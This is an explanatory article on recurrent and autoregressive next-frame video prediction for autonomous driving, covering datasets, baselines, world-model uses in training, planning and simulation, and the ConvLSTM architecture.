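# Recurrent next-frame prediction for autonomous driving: why vehicles forecast future video and how such predictors are evaluated

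## What does it mean to predict the next frame of a driving video?

A next-frame predictor takes recent video from a camera and estimates the next image the camera will record. In autonomous driving, the camera is mounted on a car, known as the ego vehicle. Developers usually want a few seconds of predicted video rather than a single image, so they run the predictor repeatedly on its own output. Some early work, such as *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016), used prediction mainly to help a neural network learn about objects and motion without labelled examples. The same task now underlies many driving world models, which are learned models of how a traffic scene evolves, usually given the ego vehicle's actions.

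### The task

The frames observed so far are x₁, x₂, …, xₜ. Each frame is a grid of numbers whose size is width times height times three colour channels. The predictor estimates the next frame, xₜ₊₁. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes the general version, in which the predictor takes a run of observed frames, called the context frames, and predicts the next m frames. The horizon is how far ahead the last of those m frames lies, in frames or seconds.

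What a car's camera records next depends partly on what the car does, so many predictors also receive an ego action aₜ, such as a speed and a steering command:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks an estimate. In *Does the Action Matter?* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, 2026), for example, the network receives the last four frames, the car's speed and yaw rate (how fast it is turning) at each frame, and the average speed and yaw rate over the coming interval. The frames are class maps, in which every pixel has a label such as road, car or pole. Other systems use colour images or a latent, which is a compressed, learned representation of the image, but the task has the same form. During training, the action is the one the vehicle executed, but in use it can be one the car is only considering. *DA-WAM* (2026) describes several recent driving models that forecast a different future for each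 candidate manoeuvre.

The same past can lead to different futures, so a user may want more than a single estimate. A model can instead estimate a probability distribution, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ), from which one can draw several possible next frames. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model in these probabilistic terms and traces the idea to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

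Training needs only recorded video. The developer computes a forecast from the frames up to t, compares it with the actual next frame, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The simplest comparison is the mean squared error, which averages (x̂ − x)² over all the pixels. As Oprea and colleagues point out, the next frame serves as the label, so nobody has to annotate the video. Strictly, this is true only for raw video. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, for example, obtained their class maps from a separate network that had learned from human labels. A recording also contains only the future that followed from what the driver did. If the driver kept going, the recording doesn't show what would have happened if they had braked.

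How hard it is to predict the next frame depends on the frame rate. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m every second, or 1.4 m per frame at 10 frames a second. At that rate, a six-second forecast takes 60 frames and spans 83 m of road. At 30 frames a second, the car moves less than half a metre between frames, and the next image barely differs from the last. Researchers therefore match frame rates before they compare results. For example, *PreCNet* (2020) keeps every third frame of a 30-frame-a-second dataset to match another dataset's 10 frames a second.

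### The datasets

Five public collections account for much of the evidence on driving video.

- KITTI comes from a station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, where Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*, recorded six hours of daytime traffic in 2011, with cameras running at 10 frames a second.
- Caltech Pedestrian is about ten hours of Los Angeles traffic at 30 frames a second. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, stabilised the video against the pitching of the car, so it may be a little kinder to a predictor than a raw camera feed.
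- Cityscapes covers 50 cities, most of them German. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, supply 30-frame snippets at 17 frames a second, with detailed human labels on the 20th frame, and they avoided heavy rain and snow.
- nuScenes holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, used six cameras at 12 frames a second and included night and rain.
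- Argoverse 2, from six American cities, is really three datasets. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, offer 1,000 sequences with camera video, a large set of laser scans, and 250,000 scenarios that contain only the tracked movements of road users.

The choice of dataset limits what a test can show. A Cityscapes snippet lasts 1.8 seconds, which is too short to check a six-second forecast. A common test is to train a model on KITTI and score it on Caltech Pedestrian, so that at least the city, camera and continent are different. Lotter and colleagues did this in 2016 with roughly 41,000 training frames, a little over an hour of driving.

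### Two senses of "recurrent"

In the strict sense, a recurrent network carries a memory. At each frame it updates a state h from the previous state and the new image, and it computes its forecast from that state:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),  x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ)

The state has a fixed size however long the video runs. *On Training Recurrent Networks with Truncated Backpropagation Through Time in Speech Recognition* (2018) uses a running total to show how a carried state differs from a function of only the last k inputs. A network can keep the sum of everything it has received by adding each new number to its state, but no function of the last k numbers can do that once the sequence is longer than k. Similarly, if a cyclist disappeared behind a parked van three seconds ago, a carried state may still hold some trace of the cyclist, whereas the four context frames of Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo reach back about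 half a second.

People loosely call a predictor recurrent when it feeds its output back in as input. It predicts frame t+1, treats that frame as if the camera had recorded it, and then predicts frame t+2. This usage has a precedent in a 1986 design by Michael Jordan, described in the textbook chapter *Sequences, Time, and Memory*, in which a network's previous output became an extra input at the next step. This is now mostly called autoregression. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024), which is about language models, distinguishes recurrent networks, which reuse earlier hidden states, from autoregressive ones, which reuse only earlier outputs. A predicted video frame carries forward only what is visible in it, so an autoregressive predictor loses a hidden cyclist once the last frame that showed the cyclist leaves its context.

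A predictor can carry a state from frame to frame without feeding its predictions back as input, and vice versa. PredNet, by Lotter and colleagues, updates a carried state at every frame and needs no feedback to predict one frame ahead, though Lotter and colleagues also fed its predictions back to predict further. The network of Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo has no carried state and predicts further ahead only by feedback. It is clearer to keep "recurrent" for the carried state and to call a fed-back forecast a rollout. Any rollout, with or without a carried state, can suffer from drift, the growing departure from correct or realistic video as errors accumulate.

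Having a state does not guarantee a long memory, though. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) proves that a feed-forward network with a limited context can approximate a recurrent network well if the recurrent network is stable, which roughly means that the influence of old inputs fades.

### Why driving video is hard

When a camera is on a moving car, nearly everything in the picture shifts, and by different amounts, whereas most of the picture stays still when a fixed camera films a street. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears F·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where F is a constant of the camera. The figures that Dollár and colleagues give for the Caltech camera imply that F is about 1,000. If the car drives 1.4 m straight on, a post that was 2 m to the side and 10 m ahead moves outward by about 32 pixels, while a post at the same offset but 50 m ahead moves by about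 one. Turning sweeps the whole view sideways. One left turn in Cityscapes, at 0.36 radians a second, would shift the centre of an image from a camera with this value of F by about 36 pixels in a tenth of a second.

A predictor needs some information about depth, which an ordinary camera does not measure. *Geometry-Based Next Frame Prediction from Monocular Video* (Mahjourian, Wicke and Angelova, 2016) uses a recurrent network to estimate the scene's depth explicitly from earlier frames, then computes the next frame from that depth, the current image and the camera's path.

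A predictor cannot use geometry to work out what the camera has not yet recorded, and new road and buildings constantly come into view at the edges of the frame and from behind other objects. Lotter and colleagues report that PredNet extended sky and tree textures into the unseen part of the view as the car turned, and filled in the ground behind a passing car. Such guesses are reasonable for sky but much riskier for the space behind a parked van, where there may be a pedestrian. In the Caltech data, over 70% of pedestrians are partly or fully hidden in at least one frame.

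Other road users also make their own decisions. Oprea and colleagues open their survey with a pedestrian who appears from behind a white car, intending to cross, and an autonomous car that has to decide whether to brake. They consider most of a car's movement largely deterministic and only a small part uncertain. That seems fair for ordinary traffic, but the uncertain part includes the swerve or the step off the kerb that a safety system is meant to handle.

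Pedestrians also tend to be small in the image. About 68% of those in the Caltech data are between 30 and 80 pixels tall, in images of 640 by 480 pixels. Dollár and colleagues calculate that at 55 km/h, a person 80 pixels tall is 1.5 seconds away and a person 30 pixels tall is 4 seconds away, so a useful warning has to come while the person is still small. If a 30-pixel figure is a third as wide as it is tall, it fills about 300 of some 307,000 pixels, or 0.1%. A forecast that leaves the person out would therefore have almost the same average pixel error. Many predictors work on even smaller images. At PredNet's 128 by 160 pixels, the same person would be about 8 pixels tall.

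### The copy-last-frame baseline

The simplest forecast repeats the last observed frame (x̂ₜ₊₁ = xₜ). It involves no learning and predicts no motion, yet it can score well because consecutive frames are so alike. It is nearly perfect when the car is waiting at a red light, but after six seconds at 50 km/h, the repeated frame shows the view from 83 m behind the car's current position.

A predictor's score means little without the score for simply copying the last frame. On Caltech Pedestrian, Lotter and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.884 for PredNet and 0.762 for copying, on a scale where 1 means identical images. The mean squared errors are 0.00313 for PredNet and 0.00795 for copying, so PredNet's error is about 60% lower. Both scores also have to be computed under the same protocol. *ContextVP* (2017) lists a structural similarity of 0.779 for copying on the same dataset.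 One difference is that Lotter and colleagues average over nine predicted frames in each clip, while *ContextVP* scores only one.

The baseline also varies with the horizon and the dataset. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo score class maps by mean intersection over union, which for each class divides the area where forecast and truth agree by the area covered by either. A perfect score is 100. The learned forecaster in this table receives no action input.

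| Dataset | Horizon | Copy last frame | Learned forecaster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.18 s | 55.8 | 70.2 | 14.4 |
| Cityscapes | 0.54 s | 40.8 | 57.0 | 16.2 |
| BDD100K | 0.2 s | 49.1 | 54.9 | 5.9 |
| BDD100K | 0.6 s | 38.2 | 45.0 | 6.8 |

On Cityscapes the learned score falls by 13 points between the two horizons, but the margin over copying grows. On BDD100K, a large American collection, the same design gains less than half as much. (The truth there comes from a labelling network and not from people, so the two datasets are not strictly comparable.)

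Copying the last frame can even score better than a trained network. *Decomposing Motion and Content for Natural Video Sequence Prediction* (2017) reports that copying beat the paper's own network overall on UCF101, a set of clips of human actions, because clips with very little motion raised its average score. The network did better on the clips with the most motion. *Photo-Realistic Video Prediction on Natural Videos of Largely Changing Frames* (2020) found a similar pattern on Caltech Pedestrian, where its models did better than earlier networks when the motion was large, but not when there was little or none. An average over uneventful driving can therefore hide how well a network predicts the high-motion frames that matter.

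A trained network may also copy earlier frames. According to *PredNet and Predictive Coding* (2019), PredNet repeats the previous frame when the last two frames give no cue of motion or when the frame rate is low. *Pyramidal Predictive Network* (2022), which proposes a rival design, argues that PredNet's output can look sharper only because it reproduces earlier frames. The 2019 review reports its scores as the improvement over copying, and more papers could do the same.

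### Forecasting paths instead of images

Much of the work on prediction for self-driving cars uses no images. In path forecasting (also called motion or trajectory forecasting), other software first detects and tracks the road users, and the forecaster predicts only where they will go. In Argoverse 2, by Wilson and colleagues, the forecaster receives five seconds of positions, velocities and headings, together with a detailed map, and predicts the next six seconds at 10 steps a second. The forecast for one road user is 60 points on the ground, or 120 numbers. A video forecast of the same length would contain about 3.7 million numbers, even at PredNet's small image size.

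Path forecasts are in metres, and Wilson and colleagues describe them as primary inputs to motion planning, the software that chooses the car's own route. A predicted video gives no distances until another program extracts them. Both kinds of forecaster can learn from what happened next in the recording, but the path forecaster depends on a tracker, so its forecast omits anything the tracker missed, as well as a pedestrian who has not yet stepped out from behind the van. Position, velocity and heading also leave out cues such as brake lights or a head turned towards the traffic. Video keeps these cues if they are still visible after the images are shrunk, but a low average pixel error is not evidence that the predictor uses them.

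## What do vehicles and their developers use predicted video for?

Developers use video prediction mainly to train driving networks, estimate what a car's perception software is about to report, compare possible paths, build simulators, and look for scenes unlike those a system learned from. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists three of these uses for driving: simulators, state spaces for planning, and extra supervision during training. The requirements for the forecast differ with each use. A simulator must produce images that driving software can process as if they came from a camera, whereas a network that predicts video only as a training exercise may never produce an image on the road.

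### Learning from unlabelled video

Many networks that drive from camera images learn by imitation, which means that developers train them on recorded video to reproduce the human driver's path. Training the network to predict the video too gives it much more feedback from the same unlabelled recording, because a few seconds of video contain far more numbers than the path driven in that time. After training, the developer can remove the part that predicts video and keep the rest of the network. Lotter and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2016, using PredNet's internal features to estimate steering angles.

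*X-Foresight* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, applies the idea to about 280,000 hours of driving with seven cameras. At each step the network predicts the car's next action, a map of the surroundings from above, and a set of vectors that describe what each camera will record. Training minimises

L = L_action + α·L_camera + β·L_map

L_action measures how far the predicted actions are from the driver's. L_camera measures the distance between the predicted vectors and the vectors that a fixed image network computes from the real future frames. L_map compares the predicted map with the true one. The weights α and β set how much the camera and map forecasts count. A separate renderer can turn the predicted vectors into pictures, but the network can choose an action without it.

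XPeng's team argues that ordinary next-frame prediction is a poor training task because consecutive frames are so similar that copying the last one is a strong baseline. X-Foresight therefore predicts one second at a time, as four frames per camera. Later in training, the interval between the starts of successive predicted seconds grows from one second to three. The team also draws more of the training examples from moments near hard braking, acceleration or swerving.

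To see whether this made the car plan better, XPeng scored planning after a single forward pass, with no generated video. Any gain therefore came from training. In matched runs with 1, 6 and 21 predicted seconds per example, the collision rate was 0.263%, 0.262% and 0.245%. XPeng then took the network with six predicted seconds and continued its training in four ways:

| Continued training | Collision rate |
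|---|---|
| 6 predicted seconds, as before | 0.270% |
| 21 predicted seconds | 0.238% |
| 21, with wider spacing | 0.230% |
| 21, with wider spacing and more examples near hard manoeuvres | 0.216% |

In the largest comparison, on 1,024 GPUs, the full method had a collision rate of 0.191%, 16% lower than the baseline's 0.228%.

These runs show that predicting further ahead helps. They are weaker evidence on whether predicting camera views helps at all, because the matched runs differ only in the horizon. Small differences also mean little, since extra training alone moved the collision rate from 0.262% to 0.270%. The 0.037-point gain in the largest comparison is several times bigger, but it comes from XPeng's own data, which outsiders cannot check.

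In one of XPeng's examples, a car approaches a red light at a junction at night. The baseline plans to stop, while X-Foresight plans to continue without braking, which XPeng says is because it anticipated the signal change. The light turned green before the car arrived, so X-Foresight's plan matched what the human driver did. But a car that acts on a predicted green light has to be able to stop if the light stays red, and matching one recording does not test that.

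A smaller experiment isolates the effect of prediction better. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict compressed image features, then discarded the predictor and kept the small component that compresses the features. They built this component into a simple imitation network and trained the whole network. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded driving, it scored 85.4 out of 100 on EPDMS, which combines safety checks with measures of driving quality such as progress and comfort. An identical network whose compressing component started from random values scored 80.2. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) also pretrains on driving video by predicting features, and reports better transfer than earlier world-model pretraining, so what a network predicts probably matters too.

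This use does not require a good forecast. XPeng's camera vectors decode into blurry images because each represents an average of many plausible futures, but planning still improved. The approach works only if the features that help a network predict also help it drive.

### Predicting labels before the frame arrives

Driving software often uses semantic segmentation to convert each image into a label map, like the class maps that Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo forecast. In *Predicting Deeper into the Future of Semantic Segmentation*, Luc, Neverova and colleagues (2017) introduced semantic forecasting, which predicts the label map of a future frame. They argued that predicting raw colours is needlessly complicated when many applications only need predictions of where things will be.

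The experiments used Cityscapes clips at 256 by 128 pixels. An existing network labelled the frames that had no human labels, and the forecaster trained on those labels. It received four label maps, three frames apart, and predicted the next one, 0.18 seconds ahead. Feeding its output back in twice extended the forecast to 0.54 seconds. The table gives the mean intersection over union with the human labels.

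| Method | 0.18 s | 0.54 s |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last label map | 49.4 | 36.9 |
| Shift the last label map along the measured motion | 59.0 | 44.3 |
| Predict colours, then label them | 23.0 | – |
| Predict labels (best network) | 59.4 | 47.8 |
| Label the real future frame | 68.8 | 68.8 |

Predicting colours first did much worse than copying, even though the predicted images resembled the real ones more closely than a copied frame did, with a structural similarity of 0.77 against 0.65. Luc and colleagues suggest that artefacts in the predicted images degraded the labelling network's output. Newer networks make much sharper images than their early colour predictor, so the gap would probably be smaller today. Still, a forecast can evidently beat copying on image similarity and be less useful to the software that processes it.

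Simple motion explains most of the gain at the shorter horizon. The second method in the table measures how each part of the image moved between the last two frames, then moves the labels by the same amount. It comes within half a point of the best network at 0.18 seconds. At 0.54 seconds the network leads by 3.5 points, or by 3.8 for people and vehicles alone. The later network of Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo beats copying by a larger margin, but the two papers give different scores for copying, so their protocols differ.

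Luc and colleagues also tested forecasts of up to ten seconds on ten sequences from Frankfurt. The network's clear advantage over copying lasted only for the first two seconds. After that, the predicted maps blended the classes into an average of the possible futures.

Later papers changed the inputs and outputs. *Segmenting the Future* (2019) predicts label maps at three horizons directly from colour frames, so a car would not have to label the past frames first. *Predicting Future Instance Segmentation by Forecasting Convolutional Features* (2018) forecasts a network's internal features and uses them to separate individual objects. This separation matters for driving because an ordinary label map merges two pedestrians standing side by side into one region.

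Short forecasts could also compensate for processing delay. Perception software takes time to run, so its output describes a moment that has already passed. If the delay is 0.18 seconds, a car at 50 km/h moves 2.5 m before the label map is ready. Using this outdated map corresponds to the "copy" row of the table, which scores 49.4, compared with 68.8 for a system with no delay. A forecast recovers about half of that loss, but shifting the labels along the measured motion recovers nearly as much, and running a forecaster adds to the delay it has to cover. This use requires accurate positions over a few tenths of a second and mostly doesn't need alternative futures.

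### Comparing possible paths

In planning, a system can forecast what would follow from each of several paths, score the forecasts, and pick the best-scoring path. This requires action conditioning, which means giving the predictor the planned action as an input. The predictor must also be accurate for manoeuvres that the driver in the recording never made.

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Driving into the Future*, built an early planner of this kind that works with images. Their system, Drive-WM, has four steps:

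1. An existing planner, VAD, proposes one path for each of three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right.
2. The world model generates video from all six of the car's cameras for each path.
3. Ordinary detection software finds road users, lane lines and kerbs in the generated video.
4. The system multiplies a score for distance from other road users by a score for staying properly in the lane, and selects the path with the highest product.

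Because of the multiplication, staying neatly in lane cannot compensate for passing too close to another car. The system can plan several moves ahead by repeating the procedure from the chosen path.

On nuScenes, VAD had an average collision rate of 0.93% over horizons of one to three seconds when it received a random command. Using predicted video to choose among the three paths cut this to 0.26%. When VAD received the command that matched what the driver did, its rate was 0.22% without predicted video.

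A random command is a weak baseline because a car that follows a route already has instructions for the next junction. Drive-WM did not improve on the correct command. The experiment does show that the generated video contained enough information to tell a sensible manoeuvre from a bad one. The test was also open loop, so the software never controlled a car. The collision rate compares its planned path with the recorded movements of other road users, who could not react to it.

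The AD-E2E-JEPA system of Zhu and colleagues can compare many more paths because it predicts features rather than images. A large image network, which they leave unchanged, turns each front-camera frame into a grid of vectors. A small learned component, the projector, then reduces the number of vectors by a factor of 16 and shortens each from 1,024 numbers to 256. The predictor uses the compressed features of the last four frames and a planned movement to compute the features of the frame half a second later.

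The planner starts with 256 candidate paths from a library of 8,192 typical ones. For each candidate, it makes a rollout of eight frames, or four seconds. It then compares the last predicted features, ẑᵢ, with the features z of an image that shows the goal:

Cᵢ = ‖z − ẑᵢ‖²

The candidate with the smallest Cᵢ wins. The whole procedure involves 2,048 predicted frames and takes 0.8 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

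When the compression is learned together with the prediction, the projector could reduce the prediction error to zero by turning every frame into the same vector, which would make the features useless. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by projecting the features onto random directions and adding a penalty when the resulting values don't follow a bell curve, as they wouldn't if the vectors were identical.

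One study trained four models on the same ten hours of video and compared them on 100 test scenes. The error is the distance between the end of the selected path and the car's actual position after four seconds.

| Model | What it predicts | Time per scene | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | one vector per frame | 0.7 s | 12.4 m |
| DINO-WM | full grid of vectors | 91.8 s | 3.9 m |
| JEPA-WM | full grid of vectors | 101.0 s | 4.0 m |
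| AD-E2E-JEPA | compressed grid | 0.8 s | 4.2 m |
| AD-E2E-JEPA, trained on rollouts | compressed grid | 0.8 s | 3.5 m |

A single vector per frame evidently loses too much information about where things are, while the full grid makes planning about a hundred times slower. The last row adds a training loss on the rollouts that the planner relies on. On the full set of 12,146 test scenes, adding this loss reduced the error from 6.3 to 4.5 m. Training on seven times as much video without the rollout loss reduced it only to 6.2 m. With both changes, the error fell to 4.0 m. Most of this was along the road, and about 1.1 m was sideways. Using all 8,192 candidates reduced the error to 2.8 m, but each decision then took 18.2 seconds.

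An error of 4.0 m is large when the goals are 20 m away on average. A more basic limitation is that the goal image is the real frame the camera recorded four seconds later. A moving car does not have this image yet, so the experiment tests the predictor and does not offer a complete planner. A path can also end close to the goal and still be unsafe. The system's NAVSIM score falls from 84.1 to 67.3 when the safety checks are included, because Cᵢ does not directly penalise a path for hitting someone.

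Other recent planners work without a goal image. In *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), a base planner proposes candidate paths and gives each an initial score, which is then adjusted using the features predicted for that path. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* predicts the scene from above, partly to keep the delay low. *UniDrive-WM* (2026) predicts images and feeds them back into the planner, and reports more accurate plans and fewer collisions.

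All of these uses depend on the forecast changing correctly with the path. If a predictor ignored its action input, it would predict the same future for every candidate path, and the choice among them would be arbitrary even if that future looked realistic.

### Simulating traffic

For years, developers have tested driving software by replaying recordings. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026), a trade-press account of Chinese company Baidu's simulator Apollo World, explains that the main weakness of this method is that recorded traffic cannot react to the car. If a software update makes the car change lanes a second earlier, nearby drivers would adjust in real traffic, but in the replay they keep to their recorded paths, and the test is no longer valid. Road tests avoid this problem but are slow and can be dangerous. Baidu says that each new version of its driving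 model takes more than 700,000 km of driving with a human safety operator before it carries passengers.

A world model can serve as a closed-loop simulator for driving software. It generates camera images, the driving software responds with an action, and the world model generates the next images to fit that action. The cycle repeats for as long as the images remain usable. The simulated car can go where no recorded car went, and other road users can respond to it.

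Waymo (2026), the American robotaxi company, describes a simulator that it adapted from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model by Google DeepMind. The simulator generates camera images and matching lidar data (distance measurements from a laser scanner). Engineers can control it with driving actions, the layout of roads and traffic, and text, for instance to change the weather. They can also revisit a real drive in which the car gave way and check whether it could safely have gone first. Because the simulator is generative, it can fill in parts of a scene that the cameras never captured. Waymo says that older methods, which reconstruct a 3D scene from recordings, lack these parts and so break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one.

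The filled-in parts of a scene are plausible inventions, which matters little for the back of a building but more for a cyclist. Waymo shows simulated tornadoes, floods and an encounter with an elephant, and argues that such events are almost impossible to record in quantity. That also means there is little real footage to check the simulations against. Waymo publishes many examples but no figures for how often its software behaves the same way in simulation as on the road.

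Wayve, a British company, has a similar line of models. *GAIA-2* (2025) generates video from several cameras at once, for streets in the UK, the US and Germany. Wayve released its successor, GAIA-3, in December 2025. According to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025), the company built it specifically to evaluate driving software. EVMagz reports that it has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and that Wayve trained it on about ten times as much data.

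Developers can also train driving software in generated scenes. An imitation network learns from people who mostly drive well, so its training data contains few examples of recovering from mistakes. When Wang and colleagues moved the car half a metre sideways from its recorded position, the average collision rate of VAD, one such network, rose from 0.22% to 1.59%. They then used a world model, Drive-WM, to generate video from the displaced position, and trained VAD on it to steer back into the lane. The rate fell to 0.91%, which reverses only half of the increase and is still four times the usual rate, though they describe it as near normal. Drive-WM also seems to have generated the displaced views for the test. If so, part of the improvement may come from VAD adapting to generated images.

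A network can also learn by trial and error inside the model. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes Think2Drive, in which a planner practises on many simulated drives in parallel. The simulator is fast because it computes only a compressed state of the scene and no images. The American company comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance devices, has also trained a driving policy (the software that turns camera input into actions) in a world model.

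Simulation is more demanding for a predictor than the other uses. The video has to follow the car's actions, stay stable for many seconds, show other road users behaving as people would, and preserve the details the driving software relies on. Errors can be worse when the simulator is used to train the software than when it is used to test it, because the software may learn to exploit them. For example, if simulated cars always make room, the software may learn to push in.

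### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A forecast can also serve as an alarm. When the real frame arrives, the car computes how far the forecast was from it:

eₜ₊₁ = ‖xₜ₊₁ − x̂ₜ₊₁‖

If the network normally predicts well, an unusually large error, or surprise, may mean that the scene is unlike its training data. The car could then slow down or ask the driver to take over. This method is attractive because nobody has to list the possible hazards in advance.

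But prediction error also rises for ordinary reasons. Luc and colleagues found that their forecaster did worst when objects hid one another and when the car itself moved fast. An alarm with a single error threshold might therefore go off at many normal turns. It could also miss a distant pedestrian, who hardly changes the average pixel error.

A strange scene also isn't necessarily hard to predict. An elephant standing beside the road is already visible in the context frames, so a predictor can get the next frame nearly right by moving the elephant's pixels with the rest of the scene. Over a tenth of a second, surprise mainly detects sudden change. A longer horizon would test whether the network can predict the elephant's behavior, but many familiar scenes are also unpredictable over several seconds.

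A predictor that outputs probabilities could do better, because it can account for situations where the future is hard to predict. Surprise is then −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ), which is large only if the model assigned the actual frame a low probability. These probabilities must be well calibrated, because an overconfident model would make the alarm unreliable. XPeng used a simpler method to find the important moments in its recordings, ranking them by the car's acceleration. This works well for selecting training data afterwards, but it would come too late as a warning, because the car would already have braked or swerved.

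### Pixels, labels or features?

Researchers disagree about what a predictor should output. Wang and colleagues argue for pixels because labels and maps cover only predefined categories, which miss things such as sprinkler spray and damaged road surfaces. A network that predicts raw video can learn about both without labels, and people can spot some of its mistakes by looking at the output.

The weakness of pixels is that other software has to interpret them, and generated images are harder to interpret than real ones. When Wang and colleagues ran an object detector on Drive-WM's video, it scored 20.7, compared with 37.8 on the real video (on a scale where 100 is perfect). Road mapping scored 37.7 on the generated video and 59.3 on the real video. They had even given the model the true positions of the road users and lanes, so it only had to draw the scene. Newer generators are likely to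 do better, but any remaining loss in detection accuracy will still affect a planner that relies on a detector.

Labels avoid that step. A label map is also compact, and both people and software can read it. But like a path forecast, it discards cues such as brake lights, and the forecaster learns any errors made by the network that supplied the labels.

A network that predicts learned features does not have to model the texture of every tree, and planning can be fast enough to compare hundreds of paths. Yang, Lu and colleagues, in *WorldRFT*, argue that features learned for reconstructing a scene mix perception with planning and lead to worse plans. *PlanWAM* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly studied how to predict features and less often what a planner needs from them, so it trains its features directly on planning objectives. The risk is that such features leave out anything that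 seldom affected the plan in training, such as a rare hazard.

Features are also hard to inspect. To look for errors, XPeng's team trained a separate decoder that turns X-Foresight's predicted vectors into images. They avoided the photorealistic renderer because it adds convincing detail of its own, which can hide faults in the vectors. X-Foresight thus combines the two approaches, using features for driving and pixels for viewing and longer simulation.

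The evidence does not settle which output a network should predict. Luc and colleagues compared colours with labels directly, but used 2017 networks. Zhu and colleagues compared only models that predict features. Drive-WM chooses among three paths on one dataset and AD-E2E-JEPA among 256 on another, so their results do not show which output is better. A fair test would keep the planner, data and computing time the same and change only what the network predicts.

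The choice between predicting pixels and predicting features depends largely on the use. A simulator for software that takes in camera images has to produce pixels. For planning on board, predicting features is much faster, but it is unclear whether features retain the details that matter for safety. Zeng and Dong note that gains in visual quality do not necessarily make a car safer once its own actions affect what happens next.

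### What runs in cars today

The industrial simulators run in data centres, but developers use them to test driving software that is already on public roads. Waymo reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Baidu's robotaxis operate in 28 cities, according to Gasgoo. Wayve (2026) has begun supervised rides in London through Uber. By testing or training the software with generated video, developers can influence how these cars drive without the cars having to generate video themselves.

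Prediction as a training task is closer to deployment than any other use except simulation. If the developer removes the predictor after training, the task adds no computation in the car. XPeng has tried this approach at the scale of a commercial product with X-Foresight, but does not say that the system drives its customers' cars.

Scoring several predicted futures before each decision is still a research method in the work described here. Zhu and colleagues' method takes 0.8 seconds on a data-centre GPU to compare 256 paths from a single camera, and a car at 50 km/h covers 11 m in that time.

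## How does a recurrent network predict the next frame?

Between 2015 and 2022, many next-frame predictors for driving video were built from a recurrent unit called the ConvLSTM, which keeps its memory in the same spatial layout as the image and updates it with every new frame. The networks from this period are now mostly of historical interest. PredNet has 6.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Wayve's GAIA-3 has about 2,000 times as many. Because the earlier networks were so small, researchers could change one part at a time and measure the effect.

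### The ConvLSTM

A basic recurrent network recomputes its whole state at every frame, so old information tends to fade quickly. The training signal that would teach the network to keep that information fades too. The long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from 1997, adds a separate store called the cell and three gates that control it. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and state. The input gate sets how much new information enters the cell, the forget gate sets how much old information stays, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives.

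Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, adapted the LSTM to images. They wanted to forecast rain over Hong Kong, by predicting the next radar maps from the most recent ones. Their ConvLSTM computes the following at each frame:

iₜ = σ(W_xi ∗ xₜ + W_hi ∗ hₜ₋₁ + W_ci ∘ cₜ₋₁ + b_i)

fₜ = σ(W_xf ∗ xₜ + W_hf ∗ hₜ₋₁ + W_cf ∘ cₜ₋₁ + b_f)

cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ tanh(W_xc ∗ xₜ + W_hc ∗ hₜ₋₁ + b_c)

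oₜ = σ(W_xo ∗ xₜ + W_ho ∗ hₜ₋₁ + W_co ∘ cₜ + b_o)

hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)

- xₜ is the input at frame t, either the image itself or features computed from it.
- cₜ is the cell, and hₜ is the hidden state, which the unit passes on to other layers. Together they form the recurrent state.
- iₜ, fₜ and oₜ are the input, forget and output gates.
- Each W is a set of learned weights and each b a learned constant. W_xi, for example, connects the input x to the gate i. The weights are the same at every frame.
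- ∗ is a convolution, and ∘ multiplies two grids entry by entry.
- σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1.

The third equation updates the memory by keeping a fraction fₜ of the old cell and adding a fraction iₜ of the new candidate content. If one entry of the cell records a cyclist who then disappears behind a van, and nothing new enters the cell, a forget gate of 0.99 leaves 74% of the entry after 30 frames (three seconds at 10 frames a second), while a gate of 0.9 leaves only 4%. The network computes the gates from its input, so it can learn to keep some information longer than the rest.

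A convolution computes each output from a small window of its input, using the same weights at every position. The original LSTM connects every number in the input to every number in the state. An image of 128 by 160 pixels with three colour channels contains 61,440 numbers, so connecting it to a state of the same size takes 3.8 billion weights, and an LSTM needs eight such sets. A convolution with a 3 by 3 pixel window, from three channels to three channels, replaces each set with 81 weights. This reduction relies on the assumptions that what happens at one point depends mostly on the points nearby, and that the edge of a car moves by the same rules wherever it is in the picture.

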